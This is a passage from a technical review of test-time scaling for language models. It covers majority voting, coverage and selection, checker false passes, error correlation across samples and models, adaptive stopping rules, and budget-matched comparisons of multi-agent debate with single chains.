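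Coverage rises more and more slowly because the easy questions are covered first. On benchmarks with many hard questions, the share still uncovered after $n$ paths shrinks roughly as $n^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ depends on how many questions the model rarely solves. Halving that share takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many paths, or four times as many if $\alpha = 0.5$ and 16 times if $\alpha = 0.25$.

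*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a critical review, recommends measuring coverage, selection and final accuracy separately. Coverage is the share of questions with at least one correct path, and final accuracy is coverage multiplied by the share of those questions on which the scheme picks a correct path. In Bay and Yearick's test of Llama 3.2 1B, the vote reached 45% accuracy with 88% coverage, so it picked a correct path on about 51% of the covered problems. Better selection could raise accuracy by up to 43 points, while more paths could raise coverage by at most 12.

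Most voting errors can also occur because no path reaches the correct answer. In *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, Li and Long (2026) drew nine paths for each of 500 MATH problems. The vote chose a wrong answer on 28.4% of the problems for GPT-4.1 mini and 27.2% for Qwen2.5 7B. For each model, the correct answer appeared but lost the vote on only 6.6% of all problems. On about another 21%, none of the nine paths was correct, so a better selection rule would not have helped.

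Higher coverage does not guarantee better selection. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that a larger model raised coverage with 16 paths by 2.8 points. The accuracy of the selected answer rose by only 0.58 points, which could be due to chance.

### Checkers and their errors

A sound checker accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. With such a checker, a system can keep sampling until one path passes, so its accuracy equals its coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled path is correct. Proof assistants, programs that verify each step of a formal proof, come closest to this. They check only the proof of the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that the statement matches the original question.

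Test suites are less reliable. *SWE-ABS* (2026) examined 11,041 fixes from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. All of the fixes had passed the benchmark's tests, but stricter tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). In one case, the original tests tried only text passwords, so 25 fixes passed although they failed on other kinds of input.

Such errors matter more when a system samples many times. Suppose the tests pass every correct program and 5% of wrong ones, and the system returns the first program that passes. If the model writes a correct program 50% of the time, the returned program is right 95% of the time. At 10% the figure falls to 69%, and at 1% to 17%, because each attempt is then about five times as likely to produce a wrong program that passes as a correct one.

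DeepSeek-Coder-V2's 56% on SWE-bench Lite with 250 attempts probably includes some false passes too, because the same tests selected and scored the fixes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that the best number of attempts is often small when tests can pass wrong programs. A developer can estimate the rate of false passes by reading a sample of accepted programs, especially on problems that needed many attempts.

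### The effective number of samples

Researchers also use repeated attempts to estimate a model's accuracy on a benchmark. Attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together, because some questions are easier than others. Ten attempts at one question therefore give a less precise estimate of average accuracy than one attempt at each of ten questions.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the correctness of two attempts at the same question. If $n$ attempts all have the same pairwise correlation, they estimate accuracy as precisely as

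$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent attempts. As $n$ grows, this effective number of samples approaches $1/\rho$. At $\rho$ = 0.1 the limit is 10:

| Attempts per question | Effective number at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 |

Bay and Yearick measured correlations of 0.41 to 0.61 between attempts at the same question on GSM8K and MATH, so 10,000 attempts at a question gave about as much information as two independent ones. If a developer has 1,000 model calls for measuring accuracy and the correlation $\rho$ is 0.5, ten attempts at each of 100 questions are worth about 182 independent attempts, two at each of 500 questions are worth 667, and one at each of 1,000 questions is worth the full 1,000.

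This formula describes the precision of an estimate and does not cap the accuracy of a vote. In the earlier benchmark, where each path is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, $\rho$ is 1/6, so the effective number of paths never exceeds six. If each question has two possible answers, a vote over unlimited paths is right on only the easier half. If the wrong paths instead split evenly among three wrong answers, the vote is right on every question, although $\rho$ is still 1/6.

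Bay and Yearick also tested whether repeated attempts at one fixed question depend on one another. They compared five separate sessions with the same model and found a correlation of about 0.0007, so the attempts were close to independent. The vote stopped improving because the model favoured one answer to each question.

### A bound on the gain from voting

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, derived a limit on voting that does use $\rho$. If a single agent has average accuracy $p$ and each question has two possible answers, a vote among any number of agents from the same model changes accuracy in the long run by at most

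$$2\,p\,(1-p)\,(1-\rho)$$

The proof starts with one question, which the model answers correctly with probability $p_k$. Unlimited voting moves accuracy on that question to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, so accuracy changes by the smaller of $p_k$ and $1-p_k$. This is at most $2p_k(1-p_k)$, and the average of $p_k(1-p_k)$ over all questions is $p(1-p)(1-\rho)$.

For a model with 60% accuracy, the bound is 24 points at $\rho$ = 0.5, 10.6 points at $\rho$ = 0.78 and 2.4 points at $\rho$ = 0.95. A high correlation means the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on each question, so voting can change little.

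The bound limits losses as well as gains. On the benchmark with 80% and 40% questions, it allows a change of up to 40 points, while voting between two possible answers loses 10. The bound can fail when there are more than two possible answers. If a model is right 40% of the time on every question and its wrong answers are scattered, voting over unlimited samples gains 60 points, but the formula gives a limit of 48.

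### Up to 30 agents from one model

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested teams of up to 30 agents with 13 open-weight models of 3 to 20 billion parameters. In the first round, the agents answered separately and voted. In two further rounds, each agent saw shortened versions of the other agents' responses and could revise its own. The table shows first-round results, averaged over the 13 models:

| Benchmark | One agent (%) | Coverage, 30 agents (%) | Change in vote accuracy, 2 to 30 agents (points) |
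|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.3 | 54.4 | +0.3 |
| GSM-Hard, with larger numbers | 18.0 | 28.9 | +1.0 |
| MATH | 29.7 | 47.1 | +1.3 |
| MMLU-Hard | 52.4 | 67.7 | +0.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.1 | 88.4 | +0.8 |

Adding 28 agents raised coverage by 5 to 20 points but barely improved the vote. The correlation $\rho$ averaged 0.78, and the change from voting stayed within the bound for all 65 model-benchmark pairs. For Qwen2.5 7B, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased coverage but did not improve the vote, because it mostly added different wrong answers.

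These results provide little evidence about ordinary chains of thought, because the prompts told the agents to give their final answer first and a short explanation afterwards. That order explains why a single agent scored only 34% on GSM8K. Two models reasoned before answering anyway, and their voting accuracy rose by 7.2 and 2.8 points when the number of agents increased from one to 30. The other 11 models changed by between −1.0 and +1.0 points.

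Revision helped much more than voting, but the number of peers hardly mattered. On GSM8K, accuracy rose 26.5 points with one peer and 26.6 points with 29. On the mathematics and knowledge benchmarks, it peaked at an intermediate team size and then fell by 0.4 to 1.1 points. Part of the gain probably came from the chance to reason before answering a second time, since a single agent with five times the token budget gained 12.4 points on GSM8K. The study didn't test agents revising alone, so it can't separate the effect of the peers from that of the extra reasoning.

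Results differed for numerical estimates, because averaging can combine answers that are all slightly wrong. The researchers used 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities in physics, geography or population. They combined estimates by geometric mean and counted an answer as accurate if it was within a factor of ten of the reference value. Accuracy rose only from 31.6% with one agent to 33.4% with 30, and revision made no clear difference.

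Each model had a characteristic error on each question, and averaging samples from that model cannot remove it. Suppose the true value is 1,000 and a model's estimates cluster around 20,000. With more samples, the average settles more firmly on 20,000. If $b_k$ is the model's typical error on question $k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ the variance of its estimates around that error, then with $N$ agents

$$\text{mean squared error} = \mathbb{E}[b_k^2] + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2]}{N}$$

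The first term made up about 87% of the total for a single agent, so even an unlimited number of agents could remove only about 13% of that total. Averaging helped just as little after the researchers excluded the 27% of questions with doubtful reference values.

### Teams of different models

Different models can make mistakes on different questions. Suppose three models are each right 70% of the time. Their majority vote is also right 70% of the time if they all fail on the same questions, 78.4% if their errors are independent, and 100% if no two ever fail on the same question, because at least two are then always right.

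Models may also err in opposite directions when they estimate numbers. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had an average error of 1.95 orders of magnitude on the Fermi problems, and the best of them had an error of 1.80. The five models' combined estimate had an error of 1.45.

On questions with a single right answer, mixed teams usually beat their average member but not their best one:

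| Team | Average member (%) | Vote (%) | Best member (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, best team of five | 61.0 | 83.2 | 86.8 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | 31.9 | 39.8 | 42.3 |
| *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), teams chosen for diversity | 65.5 | 78.1 | 84.7 |

Combining newer and larger models can still raise cost without improving accuracy. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,076 medical questions and combined 12 of them in a vote. The vote was right 88.0% of the time, against 88.3% for the best single model, and cost 10.2 times as much. The study also tried every possible committee and kept the one with the highest score on the same questions. Even with that advantage, the committee gained only 1.1 points.

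An equal vote lets two weaker models overrule a stronger one. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, formed all 455 trios from 15 current models. A trio's vote was on average 10 points less accurate than its best member on MMLU-Pro, and 2 points less accurate on a mix of easier benchmarks.

The result reversed when the models were about equally good. Chen took six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% and compared voting among different models with voting among samples from the best one. With three votes each, voting among different models scored 2.7 points higher on average and was ahead in all 60 ways of dividing the samples. Error correlation was 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between samples of the best model. On MATH the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

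*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) explains such gains through "effective channels", meaning sources of information that don't repeat one another. Two agents that reason in nearly the same way count as one channel. The paper reports that two diverse agents can match or beat 16 identical ones. It compares mixtures of models with the average of the three separate models, so it does not show that a mixture beats the best of them. Sixteen voting agents with different personas in their prompts scored 2.4 points higher on GSM8K and 4.0 points higher on ARC than 16 with the same persona.

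Picking the most accurate models does not necessarily give the best team. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) found that the strongest models were often the most similar and probably had the same weaknesses. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* tested a method that adds models one at a time according to how much new information their votes carry. On MMLU, the six models it chose had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 15.1% for the best model alone and 14.9% for a vote of the six most accurate. With nine models, the method's error rate rose back to 15.1%. The method also used a more elaborate rule to combine the votes, so the choice of models may not explain the whole gain.

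### Failures that pairs of models do not reveal

Developers often judge a team by the average error correlation between pairs of models. That number can miss what matters for the whole team. In the invented example below, three models answer four equally common types of question:

| Type of question | Models that fail, team A | Models that fail, team B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | All three |
| 2 | First and second | First |
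| 3 | First and third | Second |
| 4 | Second and third | Third |

In both teams, each model is wrong half the time and any two models are wrong together on a quarter of the questions, so the correlation between any two models' errors is zero. Yet a majority vote is right 25% of the time in team A and 75% in team B, while coverage is 100% in team A and 75% in team B.

A team that returns one of its members' answers can be no more accurate than its coverage, the share of problems that at least one member solves. Chen tested 67 models on 330 MATH problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, so no vote or other way of choosing among their answers could exceed 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%, which left at most 11.2 points to gain. A standard statistical model based on the average pairwise correlation predicted that all the models would fail together on only 2.1% of problems.

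Coverage is less informative for multiple-choice questions, because some agents in a large team will guess correctly. For each of 130 GPQA questions, at least one of the 52 models that had attempted them all chose the right answer. If 52 models guessed at random, the chance that they would all miss a given four-option question is less than one in a million. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions, there were ten that every model got wrong.

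Much of the possible gain may also be unattainable in practice. Chen trained or prompted four routers, programs that choose which model should answer each question. The best router recovered only 9% of the difference between the best single model and perfect selection, a result statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Error correlation can also depend on the kind of question. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims, solutions, programs and answers were good or bad. Some pairs of models had more strongly correlated errors on the bad items, and other pairs on the good items. If a committee's members tend to wrongly approve the same bad items, their unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than it appears.

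In Li and Hai's model, each agent has a hidden score that determines its vote, and $r$ is the correlation between those scores. If each agent is right with probability $p$, the error rate of an unlimited majority vote approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{r}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For agents that are right 80% of the time with $r$ = 0.6, the limit is about 14%. Three independent agents with the same accuracy would be wrong only 10.4% of the time. Li and Hai measured average correlations close to 0.6 between open models from different families, while repeated samples of one model had a median correlation of 1.00.

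They also tested how many approvals a committee should require when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Choosing the threshold according to how bad each mistake is reduced the average loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on their scale, even when they assumed independent errors. Including the measured correlations lowered it to 50.77. Most of the reduction therefore came from accounting for the severity of each mistake, which requires no estimate of correlation.

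### How many messages one agent can read

A team that exchanges text also has a hard size limit. If the final agent can read $W$ tokens and each agent sends it a report of $m$ tokens, it can receive at most $W/m$ reports. Thirty reports of 4,000 tokens take up 120,000 tokens, not counting the question and the instructions.

A larger team can pass its reports through intermediate agents, each of which combines a few of them. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, show mathematically that such a hierarchy can either strengthen a weak signal or destroy it. Suppose every intermediate agent takes a majority vote of three reports, and the original agents are only slightly better than chance. In their model, each level multiplies the small advantage over chance by

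$$\gamma\,(1.5 - 0.5\rho)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the reports' errors and $\gamma$ is 1 minus twice the share of reports that the reader misunderstands. At $\rho$ = 0.6, a 5% rate of misunderstanding gives a factor of 1.08, so accuracy grows with each level. A 10% rate gives 0.96, and additional levels push the result towards a coin toss. Liu and colleagues tested the theory in simulations that followed its own assumptions, so the factor is a guide to what can go wrong and not a forecast for a real system.

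### Adaptive stopping

Sampling a fixed number of paths uses as much computation on easy questions as on hard ones. Adaptive stopping samples a few paths and continues only if they disagree. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used version called Adaptive-Consistency.

After each path, the rule counts the votes $v_1$ for the leading answer and $v_2$ for the runner-up. It then estimates the probability that the leader is really the more common of the two answers:

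$$\Pr\big[\text{Beta}(v_1+1,\ v_2+1) > \tfrac{1}{2}\big]$$

The Beta distribution here describes which shares of the vote are plausible given the counts so far. Sampling stops when the probability exceeds 95%, or after a fixed maximum such as 40 paths:

| Votes for the runner-up | Votes the leader needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 |

Aggarwal and colleagues tested the rule on 17 datasets with three models from that period:

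| Task | Paths, fixed | Paths, adaptive | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40 | 13.8 | −0.1 |
| Common sense | 40 | 15.8 | −0.2 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 40 | 13.1 | 0.0 |
| Programming | 312.5 | 173.6 | +0.4 |

The average saving was a factor of 3.3, and the largest was 7.9. A simpler rule in Li and Long's experiments stopped when one answer led by three votes or after nine paths. For Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, it was as accurate as a vote over 17 paths and used 21% of the tokens.

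Questions whose two leading answers are nearly tied need far more paths than questions with a clear leader. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that the number of paths needed for a reliable vote grows as $1/g^2$, where $g$ is the gap between those two answers. If the gap halves, the vote needs about four times as many paths, or only twice as many with a verifier that can score the answers.

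Li and Long used this idea to move paths from easy or hopeless questions to close ones, after sampling three paths per question. With an average budget of nine paths per question, the method made 42 errors on 659 GSM8K problems, against 44 for an equal allocation, and used 6% fewer tokens. With a budget of five, its error rate was higher than that of equal allocation, 8.0% against 7.0%, because the first three paths had already used most of the budget.

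Agreement shows that a model is consistent, but the answer can still be wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, there is a 41% chance that its first four paths all agree on it and the rule stops sampling. A full vote would usually return the same wrong answer, so stopping early saves computation without adding many errors. But it also ends the search before a rarer correct answer can reach a checker. A system with a good checker should therefore keep sampling until a path passes the check, even if the earlier paths agree.

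Early stopping can also add errors by accepting a temporary lead. If each path has a 60% chance of giving the correct answer and a 40% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, the first four paths are all wrong 2.6% of the time. The rule tests the lead after every new path, so it has many chances to stop too soon, and the 95% threshold does not guarantee that 95% of its decisions match the full vote. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* describes newer tests, including MMC and CITE, that remain valid under repeated checks.

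Some methods use other evidence to stop even earlier. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that accepts a single path if the model's confidence is high enough and otherwise counts votes weighted by confidence. With Gemma 3 4B on GSM8K, this reduced cost by up to 70% compared with self-consistency and preserved accuracy. The method depends on confidence being informative, which it was not for the small models Bahuguna tested on GPQA.

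*Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) compares a chain of thought in words with a program the model writes for the same question, and stops sampling when the two agree. An arithmetic slip in the chain of thought is unlikely to recur in the program, so their agreement is better evidence than agreement between two similar chains, though a misreading of the question can still affect both.

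Adaptive methods save tokens but can take longer. As *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) points out, they generate paths one after another and let each one finish, which is slow for reasoning models with long chains. A developer can shorten the wait by running paths in small batches, for example four at a time, and checking for agreement after each batch.

The stopping rule and the maximum number of paths also need testing on labelled questions. The best setting's score on those questions will be partly due to luck. Li and Long compared 25 settings of GPT-4.1 mini on GSM8K and computed an upper limit for the best setting's error rate that should have held 95% of the time. On questions held back from the comparison, the error rate exceeded the limit in 22.5% of trials. A developer who tries many settings should report the accuracy of the chosen one on a separate set of questions.

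## Comparing a scheme with a single chain at equal cost

A team of agents nearly always uses more computation than one chain of thought, so a higher score alone does not show that combining answers helps. A fair test gives every method, including a single longer chain and self-consistency, the same budget and the same questions. It compares the answers question by question and reports the results by difficulty. Recent studies that follow most of these steps still disagree, partly because they equalize different quantities.

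### Fixing the budget

Agents that communicate read each other's answers, so a debate can match a set of independent chains in tokens written but far exceed it in tokens read. Suppose three agents debate for three rounds. The question and instructions take 200 tokens, each answer takes 600, and from the second round on, each agent also reads the latest answers of the other two. The debate writes 5,400 tokens, the same as nine independent chains, but it reads 9,000 tokens while the nine chains read 1,800.

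| What the developer counts | Number of chains that cost as much as the debate |
|---|---|
| Tokens written | 9 |
| Processor time, if writing a token takes 12.5 times as long as reading one | 9.9 |
| Money, if a written token costs five times as much as a read one | 11.3 |
| Tokens read and written | 18 |

The ratio of 12.5 follows from the cost formulas that Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, applied to Llama 3.1 70B on eight graphics processors. At the other end of the table, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, counts all tokens. A debate among $K$ agents over $T$ rounds then costs as much as

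$$k = KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r$$

independent chains, where $r$ is the written share of one chain's tokens. Here $r$ is 600/800, which gives 9 + 12 × 0.75 = 18. If every agent rereads the whole transcript in each round, the same debate costs as much as 29 chains. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, count only the tokens that agents write, which would put the cost at nine chains.

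Schemes with equal budgets can differ in how long the user waits, because nine chains can run at once while the rounds of a debate have to run in sequence. In tree search, the budget also has to include the state evaluator's ratings.

### Baselines that get the same budget

The baseline does not have to use exactly as much of the chosen resource as the scheme. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, a developer may credit a scheme with a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as much. A baseline that used no more than the scheme and did at least as well is enough to rule out a gain. On total tokens, the example debate would have to beat a vote over 18 chains to be credited with a gain, but losing to a vote over five would count against it.

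The vote over a debate's first answers is one such baseline, and it requires no extra model calls. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used it to separate the effect of sampling from that of communication in the experiments by Choi and colleagues, where the vote had beaten debate. On average, sampling raised accuracy 7.6 points above a single agent's, and two rounds of communication then lowered it by 3.1 points.

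The longer single chain is harder to arrange, because raising a model's token limit does not make the model use it. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens used between 217 and 286 on average, depending on which systems answered correctly. A sequence of agents sharing the same limit used 483 to 565. A test should therefore record the tokens each method used as well as the tokens it was allowed.

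### Comparing answers question by question

When two methods answer the same questions, only the questions that exactly one of them gets right help show which method is better. For the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, one method must get more of these questions right than the other, by at least about twice the square root of their number. If there are 100 such questions, a split of 60 to 40 is just enough, and 55 to 45 is not.

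Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a case in which no design was better than the baseline. Picking the best of 20 designs on 100 questions led to a false claim of improvement 24.6% of the time. Testing the chosen design on fresh questions reduced that to 2.0%.

Blank answers also need checking because they can distort the comparison. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) first found that debate trailed voting by 1.84 points. Some transcripts had filled the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, and left no room for an answer. The scorer counted these blanks as wrong. Rerunning those cases with a larger window reduced the deficit to 0.06 points and raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on GPQA from 24% to 82%.

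### A gain that disappears against nine samples

Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 open models, with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, on 100 questions per task. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds and then voted. The baseline was a vote over nine independent answers from the same model, so both methods generated about the same number of tokens.

| Task | One agent (%) | Debate (%) | Vote over nine samples (%) |
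|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate scored 3.3 to 6.6 points higher than one agent on the last three tasks. Compared with nine samples, it did no better on GSM8K and MMLU and scored 2.3 points lower on CommonsenseQA. The debates also took 1.6 times as long as the nine samples and used 3.4 times as many total tokens, enough for about 31 independent answers.

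The agents did correct one another. Helpful changes affected 7.6% of their answers and harmful changes 4.0%, and almost all the benefit came from the first exchange. But independent sampling was at least as accurate with the same amount of generated text.

Debate was still less accurate than voting across 80 teams of three different models. Debate reached 88.4%, while a vote over nine answers from the same three models reached 89.4%, and the 95% interval for the difference was −1.61 to −0.52 points. However, in one set of five-agent teams, debate won on MMLU by 2.8 points. Assigning personas to copies of one model lowered debate accuracy by 2.7 points on GSM8K and 4.4 on CommonsenseQA.

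Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment gives a similar picture with a measured total of tokens. Llama 3.1 8B answered 250 MMLU-Pro questions:

| Method | Tokens per question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy chain | 1,172 | 40.8 |
| Vote over 16 samples | 13,982 | 58.1 |
| Debate, five agents, three rounds | 19,571 | 56.7 |
| Mixture-of-agents, two layers | 13,409 | 50.8 |

PACE divides such a gain into two parts. If $p_A$ is the scheme's accuracy, $p_G$ that of one greedy chain, and $f(B)$ the best accuracy that methods without communication can reach on the scheme's budget $B$, then

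$$p_A - p_G = [\,p_A - f(B)\,] + [\,f(B) - p_G\,]$$

The first bracket is the effect of coordination, and the second is the effect of extra computation, whether used for more samples or more thinking. Debate's apparent gain was 15.9 points. If the 16-sample vote is used as an estimate of $f(B)$, extra computation accounts for all of that gain, and the effect of coordination is about −1.5 points (interval −6.5 to +3.5). Mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below the vote, and the interval for that difference excludes zero (−11.8 to −2.8).

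A single chain looks worse here than it should because 15.6% of the greedy chains hit the output limit, compared with 2.8% of the calls in the debate. The experiment also provides little evidence about longer thinking, because Llama 3.1 8B has no thinking mode and prompting it to think more produced slightly fewer tokens than the ordinary chain.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalysed nine published studies. Multi-agent systems had beaten a single greedy chain in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they no longer led against a sampled baseline. Most of those 53 leads over the greedy chain were small enough that they could have been due to chance. The nine studies are not a random sample of the literature, since six were sceptical audits. Only the study by Wunderlich and colleagues favoured the multi-agent systems on average.

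### Mixture-of-agents ahead of the vote

Wunderlich and colleagues ran 34 configurations of several methods with Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. They estimated each configuration's running time and compared the best results up to about 20 times the cost of one chain. The intervals come from the paper's formula:

| Method | Best configuration | Accuracy (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
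| One chain | | 64.3 | 61.3 to 67.3 |
| Self-consistency | 10 paths | 68.7 | 65.8 to 71.6 |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0 | 67.2 to 72.8 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 models, 4 layers | 71.4 | 68.6 to 74.2 |

Mixture-of-agents is clearly ahead of one chain, but its interval overlaps those of debate and self-consistency. These intervals treat each method separately, and a paired comparison could be more precise. Debate's lead over self-consistency is 13 questions, which would be significant at the 5% level only if the two methods differed on fewer than about 44 questions. That seems unlikely for methods that sample at a temperature of 0.7. Mixture-of-agents leads by 27 questions, which would be significant if the methods differed on fewer than about 190. All the multi-path scores are probably a little high, because each is the best of several configurations on the same 1,000 questions.

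The most convincing result comes from a smaller configuration, in which three copies of the model answered and a fourth call combined their answers. It reached 70.1%, higher than a vote over ten chains. With answers of 600 tokens and prompts of 200, as in the earlier example, it uses about as much running time as four chains and about as many total tokens as six. The vote had stopped improving at around ten chains, so adding more would probably not have closed the gap.

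The gains varied with question difficulty. The researchers had the model answer each question 20 times, using a single chain each time. They called a question easy if more than 75% of the attempts were right and hard if fewer than 25% were.

| Cost relative to one chain | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 94.4 | 53.0 | 8.4 |
| 1 to 5 times | 95.6 | 58.6 | 13.6 |
| 5 to 10 times | 95.4 | 60.4 | 14.7 |
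| 10 to 15 times | 96.0 | 62.1 | 14.2 |
| 15 to 20 times | 96.6 | 61.5 | 17.4 |

From one chain to the largest budgets, hard questions gained 9.0 points and easy ones 2.2. Easy questions gained more as a share of the possible improvement, because they had only 5.6 points left to gain. The schemes closed 39% of the gap on easy questions, 18% on medium ones and 10% on hard ones. Each row of the table averages all the methods in its budget range, so the table does not show which method helps most on hard questions. A developer who repeats this analysis should sort the questions by difficulty with one set of chains and measure the baseline with another. Otherwise the hard group will include questions the chain got wrong only by bad luck, and any second attempt will look like an improvement.

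A budget of five times the cost of one chain was enough to achieve more than half of the gains on medium and hard problems. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend self-consistency for budgets of up to three chains and mixture-of-agents for larger budgets.

They also tested a single chain from a larger model, a baseline that many studies leave out. One chain from the 70B model scored 64.3%. No scheme built on Llama 3.1 8B reached 53%, although the largest cost more than the 70B chain.

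### One agent with more time to think

Tran and Kiela limited thinking tokens, the ones a model writes while reasoning, and left prompts and final answers out of the count. A single agent could use the whole limit, and the agents of a team had to share it. The tasks were FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of factual questions that need several linked steps. These are averages over both sets and four models, from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families:

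| Thinking-token limit | One agent (%) | One agent, prompted to analyse longer (%) | Agents in sequence (%) | Debate (%) | Ensemble with a judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 33.7 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 36.6 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 38.9 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.4 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

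At 100 tokens, none of the systems could reason usefully. From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the highest average accuracy, which levelled off at around 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Debate and the ensemble nearly caught up at 5,000, once each agent had enough tokens. The ensemble used a judge to pick an answer, so the study did not test a plain vote.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on MuSiQue. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, its debates reached 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%. Prompting the single agent to examine ambiguities before answering raised its score to 45.5%, so much of debate's lead probably came from budget the single agent had left unused.

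Tran and Kiela explain the general result with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. A message computed from a context cannot contain more information about the answer than the context itself, so an ideal reader of the full context does at least as well as a reader of the messages. Real models use long contexts imperfectly, though, and the theorem does not account for the reasoning needed to reach an answer. The tank question contains everything needed to solve it, yet a model solves it more reliably with more computation.

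The researchers tested the first of these limits with Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue by randomly replacing tokens in the context with mask symbols or other words. The single agent did better when they replaced 30% of the tokens, but the agents in sequence did better at 70%. Irrelevant but similar sentences narrowed the single agent's lead without reversing it.

A model can also use more time to think by revising its answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič's earlier study of up to 30 agents left open how much of the gain from revision came from the other agents' answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested this by having ten copies of a model answer over three rounds and then vote. In one condition the copies read one another's reasoning, and in the other each reread only its own previous answer.

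| Benchmark and model | One pass (%) | Debate (%) | Revising alone (%) | Tokens, debate | Tokens, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 28,631 | 12,831 |
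| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Agents that revised alone did better than agents that debated in all six cases, with less than half the tokens, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, agents that read reasoning about unrelated problems did better still, at 63.2%, so the content of peers' messages cannot explain debate's large gain over one pass.

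The set-up put debate at a disadvantage by showing each agent only about 140 tokens of a peer's reasoning. The cap of 350 tokens per answer on GSM-Hard also made the single pass a weak baseline. When Bertalanič and Fortuna gave a single agent ten times the output budget to check its own work, it matched or beat the full debate with a fraction of the total compute.

### When messages crowd out reasoning

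An agent's context window has to hold both what it reads and what it writes. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, express the room left for reasoning as

$$g = W - q - (n-1)\,m - c$$

where $W$ is the window, $q$ the length of the question, $n$ the number of agents, $m$ the length of one message and $c$ a fixed overhead. With a window of 2,000 tokens, a question of 200, messages of 250 and an overhead of 50, an agent working alone has 1,750 tokens for reasoning. In a group of five it has 750, and in a group of eight it has none.

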